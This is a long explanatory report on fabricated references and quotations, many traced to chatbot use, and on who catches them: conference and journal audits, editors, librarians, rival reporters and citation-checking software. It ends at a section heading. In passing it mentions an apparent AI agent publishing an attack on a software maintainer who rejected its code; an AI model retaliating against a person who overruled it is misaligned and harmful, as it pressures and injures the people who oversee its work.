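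Ansari sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four carried the web link or identifier of a different, real paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it would find a genuine paper and might look no further. Ansari argues that such combinations of faults explain why the reviewers missed the citations. But two citations contained unfilled placeholders, one listing its author as "Firstname Lastname". Anyone who read that entry would have noticed the error, which suggests that many reviewers didn't read the reference list.

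Having several reviewers doesn't help much if each checks very few references. Most of the affected papers had only one or two false citations. Suppose a paper has 40 references, one of them fabricated, and four reviewers each open one reference at random. The chance that at least one of them opens the fabricated reference is about 10%. If each reviewer opens five, it rises to 41%. In practice, reviewers are more likely to look at references they find interesting or don't recognise. Sakai and colleagues think only someone who knows the cited work well is likely to notice a fake.

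We can't tell from the 53 papers how often reviewers catch fake references, because a paper that NeurIPS rejected over one would not be among them. Some reviewers do notice them. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) cites the researcher Johannes Schöning, who came across many fake references while reviewing for a large human-computer interaction conference.

Other audits of published papers have found similar rates:

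- Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from eight AI and computer security conferences through their software, then checked the flagged ones by hand. They confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 of 56,381 papers from 2020 to 2025.
- Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged references in 2,950 papers, and a manual check confirmed a false one in 295 of them. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.
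- Denny and colleagues searched 113,588 references in papers on computing education published since 2021. They investigated 464 suspicious ones and confirmed 30 as fabricated, in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026.
- Reporters for the journal *Nature* worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, explain that the software ranked the publications by suspicion and the reporters checked the top 100. They found at least one invalid reference in 65. In another 22 the references were genuine, and the remaining 13 were unclear.

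| Audit | Papers | References it could catch | Papers with a confirmed false reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, using GPTZero's data | NeurIPS 2025 | Any | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences, 2025 | Those with a title that matches no real work | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics conferences, 2025 | Mainly those that mention arXiv or the field's own conferences | 2.6% |
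| Denny and colleagues | Main computing education symposium, 2026 | Mainly those to the field's own publications | 2.3% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | Any, but only in the 100 most suspicious papers | At least 1.6% |

Most of these percentages are probably too low. Sakai and colleagues, for instance, mostly skipped references to work in other fields, and *Nature*'s reporters left a few hundred suspicious publications unchecked. If *Nature*'s rate held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

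But AI didn't cause all of these errors. In the conferences that Xu and colleagues studied, an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had an invalid citation, more than half the 2025 rate. Sixteen papers cited the same real study under the same wrong title, an error the researchers traced to the "cite" button on a site that hosts conference papers.

The measured rate of fabrication also depends heavily on the checker. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites an audit by Russinovich and colleagues in which about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and a security conference in 2025 had at least two probable fabrications. That is several times GPTZero's rate for NeurIPS, even though GPTZero also counted papers with just one. The two audits may have used different standards of proof, and automatic checkers can mistake a real but poorly indexed paper for a fabrication.

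### What review and moderation filter out

To find out what reviewers remove, Sakai and colleagues compared accepted papers with anonymous drafts that authors had agreed to make public. In the round that fed into the ACL 2025 conference, their software flagged at least one reference in 30.3% of the drafts and 17.7% of the conference papers. They conclude that review filters out some of the affected papers.

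These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they count unconfirmed flags. Among the accepted papers, only one flagged paper in ten had a false reference. The gap between drafts and accepted papers was also slightly wider for the EMNLP conference in 2024, with 29.4% of drafts and 15.0% of accepted papers flagged. That year, the manual check confirmed a false reference in only 11 of 2,954 accepted papers. Most of the gap probably comes from untidy references that authors corrected later, or from careless papers that reviewers rejected for other reasons.

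Papers with four or more flags give a better comparison, because about three-quarters of them contained a false reference. In the three rounds from 2025, 43 of 3,097 public drafts (1.4%) had that many flags. Among the accepted papers from both years, 77 did. Even if all 77 came from 2025, they would be 0.7% of that year's accepted papers, so heavily flagged papers were at least twice as common among the drafts. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because only about a fifth of authors made their drafts public, and the accepted papers include workshop papers that went through a different review process. But the figures suggest that reviewers reject many of the worst papers, whether or not they notice the references.

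Evidence from preprint moderation supports the same conclusion. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each cited title in several scholarly databases. Some real titles always fail such a search, so they used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess as non-existent references. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

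Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Yet an estimated 78.8% of all non-existent references got through, because moderators reject only a small share of manuscripts. arXiv's moderation is not designed to check references, so the moderators probably stopped many of the other 21.2% without noticing them, when they rejected manuscripts for more obvious faults.

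The next chance to catch a false reference comes when a journal considers the preprint. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. Authors may have corrected or dropped some of the remaining 14.7% on their own while revising, so reviewers and editors did not necessarily catch them all.

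The 85.3% applies only to preprints that a journal eventually published. If an editor rejected a preprint for its fake references and no other journal took it, it would not be among the 2,241. Peer review may therefore keep out a fair number of bad papers, even though reviewers seldom remove a false reference from a paper they like. However, authors can send a rejected paper to another journal with the same reference list.

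Grounded AI's chief executive, Joe Shockman, is more optimistic about publishers. He told *Nature* that his company's software flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which would suggest that publishers catch a large proportion of them. But some of those flags are false alarms, and journals reject many submissions for reasons unrelated to citations. The company also sells screening to publishers, so he has an interest in showing that it works.

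A journal's reputation is a weak guide to its rate of non-existent references. Zhao and colleagues found the lowest rates in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and the highest in the least influential tenth. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear trend.

### Editors who look for false references

Some editors have begun to check references themselves. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected about 25% of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to compare each reference with published bibliographies. An odd or partial match can mean that a chatbot has altered a real citation, so she looks up suspicious references by hand. Her journal may attract more fabrications than most. She only began checking this way in 2025,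 so earlier fakes could have passed unnoticed. The publisher Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, although some of these turn out to be harmless.

Conferences have also started to screen submissions. For ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, GPTZero scanned more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected manuscripts with confirmed fabrications but did not disclose how many there were. Ansari reports that reviewers had given some ICLR submissions with false citations scores of 8 out of 10.

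In 2026, reviewers for the ACL conference found many non-existent references during the normal process, according to the association's statement on its policy of rejecting papers with such references before full review. Staff then examined the final versions of accepted papers and found more than 100 further papers with the same problem. Reviewers can catch fabrications when the organisers treat them as grounds for rejection, but they still miss a lot.

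Catches by journal staff normally stay private, because the author can fix the reference or withdraw the paper before anyone else sees it. Topaz, however, told reporters about his own case. *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), a MedPage Today report, reports that he regularly uses AI tools to polish his writing. After he submitted a paper, the journal's editorial staff told him that one of his citations did not lead to a source. He was "deeply embarrassed", and he and his colleagues built software to find out how common the problem was.

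Their results appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the software checked nearly 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. It used the identifier attached to each reference to retrieve the real record, then compared the two. If they didn't match, and further filters hadn't explained the difference, it searched for the cited title in four databases. It counted the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it. By that test, 2,810 papers contained 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and reached one in 277 in early 2026.

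Review articles, which summarise other people's research and therefore depend on their references, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. In the most striking example, a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the software could check were fabricated. The fabricated references had titles that fitted the narrow subject and named real urologists as authors. A reviewer who looked up three of the 30 at random would have had a 95% chance of picking at least one fake, so it is unlikely that anyone checked more than a few.

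Topaz and his colleagues could not tell how many of the fabrications came from AI. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent papers, and deliberate fraud could also produce them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces medical reviews, complaining that the letter gave too little detail about how its AI system worked.

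### Why the two largest audits disagree

Zhao and Topaz both studied PubMed Central and found a steep rise in fabrications from mid-2024, but Zhao reports a share of references and Topaz a share of papers. Zhao's rate is 0.27% of references for August 2025, and Topaz's is one in 458 papers, or 0.22%, for the whole of 2025. A paper has dozens of references, so a similar percentage means far more fabrications in Zhao's audit.

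To compare them, Topaz's figure has to be converted into a share of references. An affected paper in his audit had about 1.44 fabricated references on average (4,046 divided by 2,810), and the software tested about 39 references per paper. The rate for 2025 was therefore roughly

(1 / 458) × 1.44 / 39 ≈ 0.008%,

or one reference in 12,000. Zhao's 0.27% is about one in 370, more than thirty times as high.

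The gap probably exists mainly because Topaz's software could test only references with an identifier. *'Tip of the Iceberg'* reports that 77% of the references had a PubMed number and that the audit excluded the rest. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say that a reference could also qualify by having a DOI, the standard identifier for a scholarly publication. Either way, an invented paper has no PubMed record or working DOI of its own, so the software could catch it only if a person or an automatic process had attached a real paper's identifier to it.

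A commenter on Retraction Watch's article made this point and gave the example of a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine apparently fabricated references. Topaz's audit would have missed the paper for two reasons: the references' DOIs led nowhere, and the journal isn't in PubMed. Missing identifiers could explain the whole gap if the audit overlooked about 97% of fabrications, which is a high share but plausible when the test excludes most references to papers that don't exist. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers measured the software's precision, which was 91%, but not its recall.

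Zhao's method could test any reference with a title, but it doesn't establish that any particular reference is fake. If researchers began citing more obscure reports or very new papers after 2022, some of those real works would also fail the search and add to the excess. Zhao and colleagues tried to limit this by removing non-academic references and checking Google Scholar. They regard their total as a low estimate, partly because a real title with invented authors passes their test.

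The *Nature* sample gives a rough check on both audits, although it covers all subjects and only large publishers. Its confirmed rate of at least 1.6% of publications is about seven times Topaz's rate for 2025. Zhao's rate works out to about 14 non-existent references per 100 papers. If affected papers averaged 1.44 each, as in Topaz's audit, nearly one paper in ten would be affected. The true share for 2025 is probably well above Topaz's figure, but there is no good evidence yet on whether it is as high as Zhao's rate suggests.

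Looking up a reference can also mislead a careful reviewer, because Google Scholar can create an entry for a fake paper from another paper's reference list. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a non-existent paper, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become more common since 2024.

### How news editors caught invented writers

Journalism editors deal directly with writers, and in several recent cases the writer gave them more reason for suspicion than the article did. Tobitt's *AI in journalism*, a list of incidents kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, describes five cases that editors caught, two of them involving the same supposed freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard".

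*Wired* published a story by Blanchard in May 2025 and took it down soon afterwards, after she made an unusual request for payment. The magazine looked more closely and concluded that the story was an AI fabrication. *Wired* admitted that it had not fact-checked the story properly and that no senior editor had reviewed it, although first-time contributors should generally get both. Jacob Furedi, the editor of *Dispatch*, became suspicious when Blanchard sent him a pitch. He alerted Press Gazette, which could not verify the people named in most of her published articles.

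The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, published an opinion column about the gig economy in April 2026. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, thought the column was ordinary until the writer sent an invoice in a different name. He then found that the social media links in the writer's emails were all dead or nonexistent. The photograph was AI-generated too. Edwards removed the column and withdrew three planned columns by different new writers.

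In June 2025, editors at *The Grind*, a Toronto magazine, caught a fabricated article before publication. It described the interiors of two local restaurants and included direct quotations, but the editors realised that the writer was not in Canada. The writer admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors reviewed their other commissions and strongly suspected that AI had written seven more. When they asked those writers for their sources, some gave fake phone numbers and addresses. The magazine had to delay the issue.

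Nicholas Hune-Brown of *The Local*, also in Toronto, commissioned an article on private medical memberships from a freelancer called Victoria Goldiee. He began to doubt that she lived in Toronto because she claimed to have written for publications in so many places. She also claimed to have already done several interviews, but a doctor she named as an interviewee denied having spoken to her, as did people quoted in her earlier articles. After his investigation in November 2025, four publications, including *The Guardian*, removed articles by her.

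| Editor's outlet | First clue | Published the writer's work first? |
|---|---|---|
| *Wired* | Unusual request for payment | Yes |
| *Dispatch* | Suspicious pitch | No |
| Mississippi Free Press | Different name on the invoice | Yes |
| *The Grind* | Writer outside Canada | No |
| *The Local* | Doubts about the writer's location and past work | No |

In at least three of the five cases, the first clue was about payment or the writer's background. *The Grind* is a mixed case, since the writer's location mattered only because the article described places in Toronto. Tobitt doesn't explain what was wrong with the pitch to *Dispatch*, so a false claim in it may have exposed Blanchard. No editor in the five cases began by phoning someone quoted in a finished article, although Hune-Brown confirmed his suspicions that way.

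Checking for these clues takes an editor almost no extra work, because somebody has to process the invoice anyway. But invoices arrive late, so *Wired* and the Mississippi Free Press had already published the articles by then. The clues also don't help when a real journalist with a real address uses AI to invent a quotation. Editors may catch those quotations too, but they can correct a draft without telling anyone, so we can't tell from five publicised cases what most editors check.

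Editors who catch a deception but keep quiet about it can let the same writer try again elsewhere. When Edwards looked into the writer of the gig economy column, he found another editor who had already had the same experience with the writer but discovered the deception before publishing anything. The Mississippi Free Press learned of it only after it had run the column. Furedi instead went to Press Gazette, whose inquiries led several other publications to remove Blanchard's articles.

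## Readers, rival reporters and people falsely quoted or cited

Press Gazette had no part in commissioning or editing Blanchard's articles, so its reporters were outsiders. Outsiders normally see only the published text, without the pitch, invoice or early drafts that can make an editor suspicious. But people can often recognise a false quotation or reference under their own name at once. Librarians have to find an article before they can supply it, so they can discover that it doesn't exist, and a rival reporter who exposes a fabrication gets a story. Outsiders also far outnumber gatekeepers, since three or four people may review a paper that hundreds go on to read.

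### False references that scholars and librarians found

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, studies how to spot fabricated papers. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified him that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited his work. Naddaf and Quill report that he did not recognise the reference. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting.

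A reviewer who looked up that reference might have found the real preprint and attributed the differences to carelessness. Cabanac knew without checking that he had never published the work in *Nature*, but he needed the Google Scholar alert to learn of the citation. Google Scholar presumably matched the altered title to his preprint, and a wholly invented title might not have triggered an alert.

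Other people may notice a false reference before the person it names does. Ivan Oransky co-founded Retraction Watch, a news site about flawed research. The site's article *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025) describes a paper that credited him with a 2019 *Nature* article he never wrote. Retraction Watch introduces the case as one of many tips it had received about fake references, so someone else probably noticed the false reference before Oransky did.

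The paper came out on 13 November 2025 in the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*. It criticised PubPeer, a site where anyone can comment on published research, as open to misuse. Five of its 17 references did not exist, including one attributed to Elisabeth Bik, another well-known investigator of bad research. PubPeer's users had reason to read the paper closely, and they left dozens of comments. Within six days the journal added a note acknowledging concerns. Its editor-in-chief, who was also the paper's last author, said two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes and that this had caused problems.

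Some scholars falsely named as authors can confirm a fabrication as soon as a reporter asks. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* examines an editorial that three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* wrote for their own journal in May 2026. At least nine of its 31 references were nonexistent or had the wrong authors or journal. John Skrentny and Brendan Cantwell, two US researchers, told the site that they had not written the papers listed under their names, which is stronger evidence than failing to find the papers in a database.

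Librarians discover false references when people ask them for the articles. A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England wanted to read two references from a paper on mental health after bowel surgery and couldn't find them. As Retraction Watch reported in March 2026, the hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, opened the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles. She then searched for every reference in the paper, and 12 of the 14 did not exist.

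Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, also discovered fake references because she wanted to read them. Retraction Watch's *The case of the fake references in an ethics journal* recounts how she came across a paper in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* about whistleblowing in Ethiopian educational institutions and found that some of the references that interested her didn't exist. She checked all 29 and concluded that at least 19 were fabricated. One author said that the team had used ChatGPT to generate the references but that the research and data were real. Eleven of the fakes cited the *Journal of Business Ethics*, which Springer Nature also publishes, so the publisher could have checked them against its own records.

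Scholars who want to rebut a paper have much the same reason to check its references as a litigant has to check an opponent's citations. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas against the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that permits performance-enhancing drugs. *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy* (Gibson, 2026) describes Ognjen Arandjelović's reply, published in *Bioethics* seven months later. Arandjelović criticized Demas's reasoning and also pointed out that several of his citations were false, which apparently no reviewer, editor or earlier reader had noticed.

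Waite and Moore each found papers in which most of the references were fake. As with court briefs, a reader who checks only a few references is far more likely to catch such a paper than a paper with a single fake. Topaz told ThePrint that 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two fabricated references. Readers are therefore likely to catch the worst papers but miss most of those with only one or two fakes.

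### False quotations that reporters and readers found

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular software library for making charts. Shambaugh had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the story attributed quotes to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written. He said so in a note he added to the blog, and Ars Technica withdrew the story on the day it appeared.

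Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters on the story, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrase for Shambaugh's words. His co-author or an editor could have compared the quotations with Shambaugh's public blog. But Shambaugh had more reason to read the story closely, because it was about him.

People who often speak in public may be less certain what they have said. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, wrote a post on his journalism blog about a special online issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). According to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), he attributed invented quotations to eight commentators, none of whom had appeared in the issue. The article's writer, one of the eight, spent some time searching for any occasion when they might have made the remark about "immersive knowledge".

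Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, had grown suspicious of the post and contacted CJR. He found unverifiable quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts, and NRC exposed its former editor. Tobitt adds that in late 2025 Vandermeersch himself had noticed AI-generated quotations in two posts but not corrected them.

CJ Baker of the *Powell Tribune* caught the AI fabrications at a direct competitor, the *Cody Enterprise* in Wyoming. Hanson (2024), in *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes*, reports that Baker regularly read the *Enterprise* to keep up with its coverage and noticed odd quotations and robotic phrases in stories by a new reporter, Aaron Pelczar. One story about a parade ended by explaining how news articles put the most important information first.

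Baker also knew whom to ask about suspicious quotations. Some in a story about poaching sounded as if they came from a news release, but the agencies involved had not issued one and didn't know where the words had come from. Seven people told him that Pelczar had quoted them without speaking to them. The *Enterprise*'s editor, who had missed the fabrications, later found that people who were falsely quoted thought the quotations sounded like something they would say, but knew they were false because they had never talked to Pelczar. The state governor's staff learned of two false quotations only when Baker called, so the people best placed to recognise a fabrication may not have read it.

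A reporter who expects a good story will sometimes check with every person falsely quoted. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth, came out in May 2026 after five rounds of editing. Rosenbaum (2026) writes in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* that he and his editors caught the obvious AI errors, such as dead links, but missed some false quotations that read smoothly. Five days after publication, the *New York Times* reporter Ben Mullin asked him for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military research agency.

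Nobody could come forward to deny the unnamed researcher's words, but the book also quoted people by name. *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the *Times* story, gives their responses. The technology journalist Kara Swisher said that she "never said that". The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said that two quotations attributed to one of her books were not in it and contradicted her views, which an editor outside her field might not have known. The philosopher Lee McIntyre said that, to his knowledge, he had never used one of the phrases attributed to him, although it fitted his work. The *Times* found more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections it reviewed, and Rosenbaum later said that 26 in total did not hold up.

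A month earlier, the *Times* had attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, that was actually an AI summary of his views. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, reposted from the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*, credits a reader called Iris with catching the error. She apparently raised it on social media the day after publication.

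The best-known newspaper fabrication of 2025 was a summer reading list that the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried in May. More than half of the books on it did not exist. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, credits 404 Media with the first report, but neither he nor Tobitt identifies who first spotted the fakes. The novelist Min Jin Lee publicly denied having written one of them, *Nightshade Market*, and any reader who tried to buy it could also have discovered that it did not exist. The list came from an outside supplier, and the *Sun-Times*'s own editors did not review it before it was printed.

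### Counting the newsroom incidents

Tobitt's tracker for Press Gazette is journalism's closest equivalent to Charlotin's database. The 13 October 2026 version has 33 entries. Two concern Blanchard and the wider review that her exposure prompted at *Business Insider*, so they count as one incident here, leaving 32.

Eighteen of the 32 involve a fabrication. The other 14 consist of:

- seven cases of undisclosed or prohibited AI use, or of chatbot text left in an article or post
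- one case of plagiarism through an AI tool
- four cases of factual errors or altered images
- two articles under the name of a real reporter who had not written them.

The table groups the incidents by who noticed them first. The tracker does not list who caught the Ars Technica incident or the Poilievre quotation, so the table relies on accounts by 404 Media and Unpublished for those two.

| First to notice | Fabrications | Other incidents |
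|---|---|---|
| Editors | 5: Blanchard, Victoria Goldiee, *The Grind*, Mississippi Free Press, "Daniel Robson" | 0 |
| Reporters at other outlets | 5: Brown Brothers Media, *Elle* Belgium, fake experts (April 2025), *Sports Illustrated*, Vandermeersch | 0 |
| People falsely quoted, named or described | 1: Ars Technica | 3: Cleveland.com, *Harper's Bazaar* NL, *Science* |
| Readers | 1: *New York Times* (Poilievre) | 4: Bristol Live, *Crikey*, *New York Times* (book review), *Wall Street Journal* |
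| An AI company | 1: Iranian false bylines | 0 |
| Unclear | 5: *Berlingske*, gaming websites, "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", *Sun-Times* book list, Thai police picture | 7: CNET, *Financial Times*, *Marie Claire* Australia, *Politiken*, *Smaalenenes Avis*, *Sydney Morning Herald*, *Telegraph* |
| Total | 18 | 14 |

Some of these decisions are debatable. A fact box in the Danish newspaper *Politiken* made false claims about an author's prizes and books, and could count as a nineteenth fabrication. Press Gazette reported on the gaming websites and on Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist whom news outlets quoted more than 30 times, so its reporters may have been the first to notice both.

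Only *The Grind* caught its fabrication before anyone had published it. Editors at *Dispatch*, *The Local* and *Türkiye Today* each became suspicious of a writer before publishing their work, but other outlets had already published the same writer. The remaining fabrications and all 14 other incidents came to light after publication, which is to be expected because the list consists of public scandals.

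Of the 13 fabrications whose catcher is known, outsiders caught eight and editors caught five. These are too few cases to compare the two groups' skill, and Press Gazette is more likely to know about its own investigations than about other people's. In one unusual case among the eight, OpenAI found that an influence operation run from Iran had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles under seven false names. OpenAI could see what the operation's accounts were doing, which no reader or editor could.

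Editors and outsiders differ more clearly in the kinds of fabrication they catch than in how many they catch. All five catches by editors began with doubts about an outside contributor. In three cases with a known catcher, a known journalist had used AI and published false quotations. Outsiders caught all three: Shambaugh, van den Bos and the *Times* reader. The *Cody Enterprise* case, which is not on the tracker, fits this pattern. Editors may well catch plenty of their colleagues' false quotations privately, but they seem to have little reason to recheck a quotation in a trusted reporter's story once it has got past them.

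Four of the tracker's eleven entries from June 2026 or later involve fabrications, all of them invented writers or experts. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, reports three other widely published experts who appear not to exist and who have no separate entry in the tracker.

### Luck, fame and delay

An invented expert is harder for outsiders to catch than a false quotation from a real one, because there is no real person to object. Someone has to look for Nicolaou's practice and find that it doesn't exist. The same is true of a reference whose authors and title are both invented.

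Real people who are falsely quoted or cited differ in how likely they are to find out. Cabanac had an alert, and he studies fabricated papers for a living. The *DARU* paper named some of the people most practised at exposing bad research, and Swisher could settle a question about her own words with a text message. A junior researcher with a common name may never learn that a paper has credited them with an article they didn't write, and people who have died can't complain.

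Even when a victim notices the fraud, the deceived publication may not find out for months. Someone impersonated the British science journalist Caroline Williams and sold an article to *Science* under her name. *Science* realised this only about three months after publication, when its staff saw posts Williams had written to warn editors about the scam. By then, the impostor had pitched several other publications.

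Delay matters because other editors treat earlier publication as evidence that a writer is genuine. The Canadian magazine *Policy Options* accepted an article by "Daniel Robson" partly because his name had already appeared elsewhere in Canada. Its editor, Les Perreaux, told Tobitt's publication that this was "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Robson had appeared in Canadian outlets more than two dozen times before he refused *Türkiye Today*'s request for a video call.

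### Caught but not corrected

A fabrication can remain uncorrected after someone catches it. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers his audit had flagged were still uncorrected, which means about 45 had received any correction. The figure dates from within about a month of the audit's publication in May 2026, and he does not appear to have updated it since.

Most of the flagged papers probably had no correction because nobody had noticed the false reference before the audit, and publishers then had only a few weeks to respond. The lack of corrections therefore doesn't show how often publishers ignore a fabrication they know about. Measuring that would require following papers from the day the publisher learned of the problem.

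The papers that individual outsiders reported have fared better, although several of them also attracted press coverage, which gives a publisher more reason to act:

| Paper | Who raised it | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dental paper | Cabanac, January 2026 | Corrected in March 2026 |
| Whistleblowing paper | Moore, 2025 | Retracted in 2025 |
| Enhanced Games paper | Arandjelović, March 2026 | Retracted in July 2026 |
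| *DARU* paper | PubPeer users and others, November 2025 | Note of concern within six days |
| Bowel surgery paper | Waite, early 2026 | Under investigation in March 2026 |

Retraction Watch reports that the whistleblowing paper was retracted. Leiter (2026) reports in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* that the Enhanced Games paper was retracted eleven months after it appeared. An outsider who reports problems in bulk may get less attention. According to Naddaf and Quill, the neuroscientist Michał Wójcik has found more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs, checked them by hand and flagged them on PubPeer. Readers who happen to look there can see the comments, but only the journal can change the paper.

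In the meantime, other authors may copy the false reference. Topaz said that some of the fabricated citations in the urinary surgery paper had already appeared in other papers and systematic reviews. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay (2025) discusses a nonexistent paper with 43 citations on Google Scholar and points out that such references existed before language models.

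Replacing a false reference can also leave the original claim without real support. After Waite's discovery, the paper's author, Marie Atallah, said she had submitted an old draft by mistake. She sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, but the site could verify only four. She then sent a third list of 25, all apparently real, and said the text and its claims had not changed. If she had based those claims on published research, she should have been able to name it the first time. Some of the claims may still be true, but a reader can't tell which ones anyone had checked.

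News organisations can correct an article in minutes, but some take much longer or do it without telling readers. The *Times* took 16 days to correct the Poilievre quotation after Iris pointed it out. In the Netherlands, the novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that *Harper's Bazaar* had misdescribed the plot of his book in a list of the best books of 2024. ChatGPT gave him a similar description when he asked about the book. The magazine took the article down, corrected it and republished it without answering his question about AI. It admitted using AI only when the broadcaster NOS asked.

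Staff at a newspaper owned by the US chain McClatchy missed an error in a story written with the help of an AI system. CJR reports that the paper later removed the line containing the error without a correction notice, apparently against company policy. A McClatchy executive said the change clarified which witness had made a statement. One of the Iranian operation's articles stayed online at the *Apalachicola Times* in Florida after a neighbouring paper took down its copy.

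### Who caught Deloitte's report

Consultants' reports go through neither peer review nor a newsroom, so they are a test of whether similar people catch fabrications outside these three fields. In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte report on the system that penalises welfare recipients who fail to meet their obligations. It had agreed to pay the consulting firm about A$440,000 for the work.

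Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the Deloitte report cited works that did not exist and attributed a quotation to a judge that was not in the judgment. He told reporters that the first error he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge knew her work well enough to react much as she might have done herself. Neither Deloitte nor the department that commissioned the report had caught the errors before publication.

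Rudge took his findings to the press, which reported them in August. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The recommendations did not change. Rudge objected that the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

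## Software that checks citations and quotations

Rudge spotted the false book because he happened to know the supposed author's work. An automatic checker instead looks up every reference in a document, including the ones that no reader would bother to open. Its main drawback is that it also flags many real references.

### How a checker works

When a brief cites *Harlow*, a checker first finds the citation, splits it into names, volume, page, court and year, and extracts the sentence it is meant to support. It then looks up the volume and page in a database and compares the details there with those in the brief. If they match, it opens the decision and checks whether the cited page, 1115, supports the sentence. Many tools for scholarly papers stop after the comparison, including those described in *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) and *CheckIfExist* (2026).

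Extracting citations causes many false alarms, because software often garbles the text of a PDF file. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 citations in 50 surveys of AI research and could not trace 939 of them (17%). İlter blamed garbled text for 737 of the 939. Only 48, under 1% of all the citations, resembled no real paper.

The lookup can also fail for reasons other than fabrication. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, the first search found no match for 4.9% of references. Removing web pages and other non-academic sources cut that to 2.33%, and repairing badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%, before a final search of Google Scholar.

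Comparing the details requires a rule for how close a match has to be. İlter scored each title against the nearest real one as

100 × (1 − *d* / *L*),

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. Three wrong letters in a 60-character title give a score of 95. İlter accepted scores of 85 or more and treated anything below 50 as untraceable. A higher cut-off flags more real references that contain typos, while a lower one lets through fabrications that closely resemble a real paper.

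The checks described so far need only a database. Checking a quotation requires the full text of the source and an ordinary text search. Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement, because a source can discuss the right subject without supporting the claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written reports on Chinese law, therefore checks whether each source supports the claim "rather than merely sharing the same topic".

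### Tests on legal citations

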